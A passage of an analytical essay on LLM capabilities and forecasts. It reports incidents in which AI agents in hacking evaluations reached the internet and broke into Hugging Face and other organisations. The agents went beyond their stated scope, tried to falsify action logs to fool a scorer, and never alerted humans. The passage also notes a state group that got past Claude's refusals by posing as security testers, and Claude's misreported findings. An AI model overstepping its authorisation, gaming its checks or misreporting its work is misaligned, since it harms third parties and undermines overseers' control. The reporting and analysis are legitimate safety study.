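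Naam's finding that the gap is growing is harder to explain away. It may mean that models improve more slowly at messy work than at benchmarks, as someone who believes in an architectural limit would expect. But people also tend to give a better assistant harder work. If OpenAI's researchers did this, the measured length could stay nearly flat while the models improved. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI could give each new model the same sample of old tasks, with the original files and instructions.

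Low reliability is also compatible with a large speed-up when somebody checks the work. Suppose that a task takes a researcher four hours, an agent gets it right half the time, and checking the result takes half an hour. If the researcher redoes the failures herself, the average time is

$$0.5+0.5\times4=2.5\text{ hours},$$

so she works 1.6 times as fast. She gains nothing if she can't tell a good result from a bad one. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment would have fooled someone who read only its conclusions.

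Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by helping people. METR concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". In OpenAI's September figures, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

Anthropic also reported that month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times as high as human evaluators did. The rise from under 1% to 26% is therefore easier to believe than the level of 26%, if the rating method stayed the same.

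### Whether assisted research counts

Faster AI research can bring the other dangers sooner even if people still choose every experiment. If METR is right about Anthropic, today's LLMs already cause part of the harm that the threshold is meant to warn about, and the matter-of-time view is partly right about this capability.

Sceptics mostly deny a different capability, that of an AI system designing its successor without people. LeCun has granted that LLMs are good at code, and Ruthenis expected them to become useful tools, so a doubling that comes from assistance need not surprise either of them. They doubt LLMs' judgement, for example about which experiment is worth running or when a result is too odd to trust. Epoch's test found current weaknesses there, but the people who ran it did not try to show that these are permanent.

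Even if AI's judgement stayed weak permanently, AI could still speed up research, up to a limit. Suppose that a share $s$ of research time goes on decisions that only people can make, and that AI eventually does everything else almost instantly. Research then goes at most $1/s$ times as fast as before, which is twice as fast if $s$ is a half and ten times as fast if $s$ is a tenth. The value of $s$ therefore matters even to someone who is sure that LLMs will never have good research judgement, but nobody seems to have measured it.

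The effect on the search for a new architecture is even less certain. AECI measures how well models do on known kinds of task, and a company can raise its models' scores with many small improvements to the methods it already uses. If the search for something as important as the transformer had also doubled in speed, the expected wait of nine years under Lindy's Law would fall to four and a half. But that search depends heavily on judgement that models still lack, so it has probably sped up less than the growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores.

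## Incidents outside the tests

METR and Epoch AI studied work that somebody wanted done, but AI systems have also broken into organisations that never agreed to take part. Those cases supply evidence that tests can't provide, because the software, data and staff were real and nobody had arranged for the alarms to go unanswered, as the UK institute did on its simulated networks.

Incidents are a poor measure of how often such attacks work. People seldom hear about break-ins that failed, which makes AI look more reliable than it is, though unnoticed successes have the opposite effect. Researchers also can't rerun an incident with one thing changed to find out whether the model, its tools or a careless victim made the difference.

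### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skill with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit one specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, so an agent given one of those tasks could only fail or cheat.

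METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Some of them discovered that they could leave notes for one another through a shared service for installing software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the string. So they set out to learn how the scorer worked, and thought Hugging Face might have that information.

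On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found a way to extract private data from the company's servers, and about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's live data-processing system and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

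People supplied much of this. OpenAI set the hacking tasks, paid for days of computing, and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. It had also trained an internal research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. That model accounted for about 95% of the attackers, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. OpenAI describes the two as comparable in scale, so the research model's persistence seems to have come from its training rather than a bigger network. But nobody chose Hugging Face as a target or directed the attack.

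The evidence that it happened is unusually good, because the company that was breached and the company whose model caused the breach reached the same conclusion. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had blamed an autonomous agent before OpenAI came forward, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in its own clean-up. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings.

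Outside scrutiny of the agents' behaviour was more limited. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact what they published. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of the material. METR found that Sol made errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

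It is hard to judge the agents' skill from the break-in because about 700 of them were trying. One could well get in even if each had only a tiny chance, and it could then post its method for the others. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, even over a very long run, though it found that coordination sometimes broke down.

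The agents' judgement was much worse than their hacking. Hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had never switched on, and broke into a company in the attempt. They could have passed by submitting the strings they already had. Some hoped that Hugging Face might be hosting the programs they had to attack, but METR couldn't establish whether they had good reason to think so. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied. Epoch AI saw the same poor judgement in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, where the work went smoothly but was based on a false premise.

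### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. People had supplied the exercises and a test environment, run by another company, that let the models reach the internet, but the models themselves got into the organisations' systems.

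Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic hadn't either until it looked, so the number of known incidents depends partly on who looks for them. The account relies mainly on Anthropic's own review, although a company has little to gain by inventing such break-ins.

Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that were involved in the three incidents, or about one in 23,500. This figure is closer to a measure of how often a test of this kind goes wrong in this way than to a success rate for hacking, because most of the runs presumably involved no attempt on an outside target. A company that runs hundreds of thousands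 of tests should expect more than one such failure.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a campaign in which people deliberately used Claude Code to break into organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. The group also chose the targets, built the harness, and got past Claude's refusals by presenting the attacks as legitimate security testing. Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret it had uncovered.

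Anthropic didn't name the victims, so outsiders can't check the percentage. Even if it is right, it measures labour saved more than independence, because the few decisions left to people may have been the important ones. If staff time limited the group, cutting the human time per intrusion to between a tenth and a fifth of what it was would let the same staff run five to ten times as many. That is a serious hazard, but this incident supports a weaker claim about the AI's independence than the Hugging Face case does, where the agents also picked the victim.

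### Did the agents do what they were asked?

LeCun has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents. He told Fortune that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s Dario Amodei ‘deluded’, Fortune reports*). He called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable", and said many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

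He has a strong case about the sandboxes. An internal team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents probing the internal network, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down the shared software service. OpenAI found that the agents had taken administrator control of the service. The company made repairs and resumed its hacking tests three days later.

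The claim that the agents did as they were asked is much weaker. Their instructions limited them to one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. METR found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were going beyond these instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions, mainly to fool the scorer they had imagined.

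A few agents limited what they would do or support. One recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

To find out why agents joined in, METR looked at 100 that joined in the busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group (an agent could have several motives). An AI classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. Reasoning text may also leave out some of what drives a model. Still, the pattern matches Hugging Face's impression. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account,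 said the agent "wasn’t trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

The behaviour also occurred outside hacking exercises, which is a problem for LeCun's argument. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete during training. When the agent couldn't open the files it needed, it tried to break through the shared software service to get them, which was not part of the task.

LeCun's claim is more plausible if "asked" covers training as well as instructions. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On this reading, the agents did what training had taught them and disregarded their instructions. That is roughly what safety researchers mean by misalignment, so much of the disagreement is then about who deserves the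 blame. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks.

None of this changes what the agents were able to do. A badly built sandbox explains how they reached the internet, although they used previously unknown flaws to do it. It doesn't explain how they got into Hugging Face's systems, which OpenAI didn't build. If LeCun is right that the agents were only following orders, someone with worse intentions could give the orders next time. METR thinks OpenAI's usual safeguards would probably have blocked many of the steps. That is reassuring about OpenAI's products, but not about a model whose safeguards the user can remove.

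### Codebreaking

Two announcements at the turn of December 2026 were about encryption, the mathematics that keeps data unreadable to anyone without the key. Neither described an attack, but both reported discoveries that concern security outside any test, and the first came with a direct statement that AI was involved.

On 30 November, Anthropic released papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on problems that mathematicians believe even quantum computers can't solve efficiently. Anthropic credits the results to work with unreleased Claude models, according to its announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). The main result is a method for quantum computers that solves some of the problems behind two new encryption standards faster than earlier methods, but only when the keys are far longer than anyone uses. At real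 key lengths, it is far slower than existing methods. Anthropic tried and failed to extend it into a practical threat. Outside experts agreed that it falls far short of breaking either standard, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

Two days later, three US agencies issued a joint statement that American AI developers had recently disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* points out that the statement didn't identify the encryption. The statement concluded that the advances pose no immediate and widespread threat. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and wrote "Yes, it’s a big deal", according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. He couldn't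 give all the details. Until somebody publishes the discoveries, outsiders can't judge how serious they are or how much of the work an AI did.

The lattice result is relevant to the claim that Carlini found hardest to dismiss, that LLMs can't generate new knowledge. A faster method for a problem that specialists have studied for years is new knowledge, even if it has no practical use. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't separate the models' contribution from that of the people who chose the problem and checked the proofs. The result is therefore good evidence that researchers with LLMs can advance codebreaking, but weaker evidence that LLMs can do it alone.

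### Which capabilities are still in dispute

An LLM agent has hacked a real organisation unaided, which is enough to refute the claim that such agents cannot. Both the victim and the agent's owner confirmed the incident.

It is much less clear how well such agents would do against an alert, well-prepared defender. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, about two days after they first got in. That supports the argument that a live security team can stop an attack like this, though the team was too late to protect the data. The agents also started with credentials that careless users had left in public. At least two of Anthropic's three victims noticed nothing, but these reports don't show whether that was because the attacker was stealthy or because nobody was watching.

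The incident also weakens the claim that LLM agents can't sustain a long project, at least when many of them work together. For several days the agents divided up work, passed notes from agents that were running out of budget to new ones, and built tools for one another. One coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments. But a group can keep working when one member loses track of the task, so this isn't evidence that a single agent could have sustained the project for as long.

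The cases don't involve biological weapons, and they provide little evidence about automated AI research. The agents ran something like a research programme, with hypotheses, experiments and shared results, but they were studying how to cheat on a test they could already have passed.

The agents took some of the steps needed for self-replication. They used other people's machines to store files and launch attacks, but the models themselves kept running on OpenAI's computers. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. All eleven of the main coordinators identified in METR's analysis had stopped by then, and the attack faded. To keep going, the system would have needed copies running somewhere else.

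## Expert surveys, forecasts and how past predictions fared

Tests and incidents are evidence about existing models. For future models, people often rely on expert opinion, and enough forecasts have now reached their target dates to check how accurate that opinion has been. Most surveys, though, have been about AGI rather than particular hazards.

### What AI researchers say about general intelligence

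The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence included a survey in its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 people who answered, 76% thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. About two thirds of respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. According to The Decoder, 53% were in North America, and the 24 researchers on the report's panel pointed to weak long-term planning and an inability to learn continuously.

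The question behind the 76% covered all current AI approaches, though people sometimes quote the figure as a verdict on LLMs. The question also left "scaling" undefined and set no date, so someone who expected AGI by 2030 from larger models plus one new training method could honestly have answered "unlikely". The project ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when models trained to reason at length were new. Academics may know less than company staff about unpublished methods, but they also have a smaller financial stake in the answer.

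When surveys ask for dates, the answers depend heavily on wording. AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2023 gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. But they gave a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. The 69-year gap is odd, because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. A year earlier, the corresponding 50% dates had been 2060 and 2164. These answers are too unstable to be a basis for expecting AGI in 2035 rather than 2060, or the reverse.

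The same researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website or fine-tune an LLM by 2028. Such questions bear more directly on dangerous capabilities, because fine-tuning is part of AI research. Readers can also check these forecasts within a few years.

### A hazard forecast that came due early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* comes closest to directly testing expert opinion about a hazardous capability. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most did not expect this until after 2030.

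Together with SecureBio, the institute then found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025, within months of the forecasts and at least five years earlier than the experts had predicted. It thinks models have probably also met a second milestone, on long written questions about biological threats. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

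This is good evidence that experts can badly underestimate LLMs, but what they underestimated was a written test. The error in the laboratory trial was in the other direction. Parry and colleagues found that virologists had made the highest forecasts, with a median of 40% of novices completing the core tasks with LLMs and 30% without. The superforecasters' medians were 16% and 8%. The real figures were about 5% and 7%, so all the groups expected too much, and the specialists appear to have done worst. (The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.)

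Biology experts have underestimated how soon models would have the relevant knowledge and overestimated what beginners could do with it. These errors don't offset each other, because a serious attack would need both the knowledge and the practical work.

The institute also asked experts to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% with protections against jailbreaking and mandatory screening of DNA orders.

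The condition about virologists was already true, so consistent experts should have raised their estimate to 1.5%. When Parry and colleagues later put a similar question to 77 people, most of them experts, the median was still 0.3%. The group was different, the question was slightly broader, and some respondents may not have known about o3. I would still be wary of treating the fivefold increase as a measurement of the danger. People find it hard to predict how they will react to news, especially when the event has a probability well below 1%.

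### Claims that have come due

The table lists what people on both sides claimed, when they claimed it, and what happened. The claims aren't a random sample, so the number of correct and incorrect claims on each side means little.

| Claim | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs are no good for mathematics or using tools | LeCun, 2024 | Wrong |
| LLMs produce words without planning the answer | LeCun, 2024 | Wrong in at least one simple case, choosing a rhyme ahead |
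| Using LLMs as agents is "an accident waiting to happen" | Marcus, 2025 | Right, though he gave no date or size |
| A model that solves an unfamiliar game will need far more actions than a person | ARC Prize, co-founded by Chollet, 2026 | Wrong for the best models within months |
| AI will replace radiologists by 2021 | Hinton, 2016 | Wrong |
| Secret algorithms will give the US a durable lead | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Wrong |
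| AI will write 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest | Amodei, March 2025 | Missed, though he left unclear whose code he meant |
| The leading AI company will reach $18 billion in yearly revenue in 2025 | AI 2027, April 2025 | Right, at about $20 billion |

LeCun has in effect conceded the first item. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Seoul in October that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have built up, except in mathematics and software development. He also said that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, but in the interview that 鉅亨網 reported, he said LLMs could not become reliable and safe. These statements are consistent only if fine-tuning makes dangerous answers rarer without ruling them out.

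Marcus has predicted LLMs' failures more accurately than the abilities they would gain. His claim that scaling alone would not produce AGI has also not been refuted, but developers have added so many other methods that nobody has tested it cleanly.

Chollet's position is the easiest to score because he attached a test to it. It took about five years for a model, o3, to solve most of his first set of grid puzzles, which is a fairly long time for a claim in this field to last. A statement about what LLMs cannot do may be accurate when made and still be a poor guide to what the next year's models can do.

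*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* assesses Aschenbrenner's predictions and puts the best Chinese models only three to six months behind the leading American ones.

### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe in detail how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent during 2027. That was the group's single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later, though critics often treat 2027 as their central forecast. The most likely year can be much earlier than the median. For example, someone might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think it more likely than not that the event comes after 2030.

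Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, graded its numerical predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The individual results varied widely. The group had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Time horizons at 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on its published graph, which contained an error. Second Thoughts reports that the speed-up of software research was furthest behind, at 17% of the prediction by the group's own estimate, and complains that the 65% figure mainly reflects benchmarks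 and data centres.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of the predictions gives 75%. The authors were grading their own work, but they published each item and chose the less flattering method.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, its 2027 events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In a note added in July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to roughly 75%, which by the same arithmetic would put those events between August 2027 and the end of 2028.

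In November, the part of the scenario that had been furthest behind schedule moved ahead of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put this part five months ahead. Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the original scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by more than a hundredfold. Both could be right, because the figures come from different companies and unreliable AI can still save researchers time when they check its work.

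### Too slow more often than too fast

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred, as Todd says he did in his own 2025 forecasts. Only the heads of AI companies mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. Todd says anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

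Eighteen months is a short record, and it covers a period in which training for reasoning happened to work very well. A scorecard on self-driving cars in the 2010s would have come out quite differently. Todd had also argued publicly that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so the result supports his own view.

Other evidence from the period is mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which the group AI Digest asked people to forecast 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's grading, respondents overestimated the year-end score on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% when it was actually 81%, and underestimated AI companies' revenue, predicting only about half the real figure.

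People close to the research underestimated how fast AI would progress in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt writes that he had expected time horizons on easy-to-check programming tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be around 20 times as long. Lifland and colleagues also underestimated the acceleration. Even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, gave under a 4% chance of a 1.7-times acceleration by November.

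### How much a bad record matters

If a capability arrives later than forecast, the forecast was wrong, but the arrival still supports the view that dangerous capabilities are a matter of time. A single success refutes a claim that current architectures can't do something. Progress at 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted could still lead to the outcome AI 2027 warns about, though it would give everyone valuable extra time to prepare.

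LeCun's errors about mathematics and tools are a reason to discount his next claim that LLMs cannot do something, particularly in software. They are much weaker evidence against his doubts about planning in the physical world. Several of his errors also come from one belief about next-word prediction, so counting them separately exaggerates how bad his judgement is.

Good records also deserve some suspicion. If 64 people each made six yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, on average one of them would get all six right, and everyone would hear about that person. Kokotajlo became well known partly through an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the scenario reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the four years that followed. That is impressive, and surely better than coin-tossing, but readers picked the scenario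 out after seeing what happened.

Surveys have the reverse problem, because organisers choose participants before anyone knows who forecasts well. Some of the biology experts had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, which probably attract people who already worry about the risks. That makes it more surprising that they expected o3's capabilities to arrive later than they did.

### Predictions still open

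| Prediction | Made by | Due |
|---|---|---|
| The need for a new paradigm will be obvious to everyone | LeCun, 2026 | Early 2027 |
| A "reasonable chance" of a disaster that kills very many people, or of a government's overthrow | Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member, November 2026 | May 2027 |
| An AI researcher good enough to replace the human ones will probably arrive | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | End of 2027 |
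| A 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | End of 2027 |
| Models will do the work of an AI researcher or engineer | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | End of 2027 |
| No AI above human level | LeCun, September 2026 | September 2029 |
| AGI | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, by April 2025 | About 2030 |

Christiano was speaking in a personal capacity. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the idea of a government falling by May an outlier. Even most people who fear such outcomes think they are more likely a few years away.

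The AI Futures Project's median forecasts have moved a great deal. They moved later during 2025. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would value more than all of its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

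Their new forecast uses several methods. They get mid-2028 by extrapolating the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report, and late 2027 by extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Most of these methods use Anthropic's data, so their results don't confirm one another independently. Cotra, who reaches superintelligence within about a year by an extrapolation she calls naive, also starts from METR's report. The several alarmed forecasts that appeared in one month may therefore amount to little more than one piece of evidence, much of which is redacted.

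In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi is a little more cautious. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

LeCun's prediction has the earliest deadline, but it probably won't settle the question, because "everyone" includes people who think the present paradigm is about to automate their jobs. He also said that recognising the need for a new approach would not mean having one. The AI Futures forecast is better defined, but it assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so it would not apply if there were a serious pause. If there is no pause and "likely" means 60%, a reader who gives even odds to the forecast and a permanent limit should favour the limit by 2.5 to 1 if the forecast system has not appeared by the end of 2027. A system that could replace a company's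 researchers would immediately refute the limit for that capability, provided the company let someone outside check.
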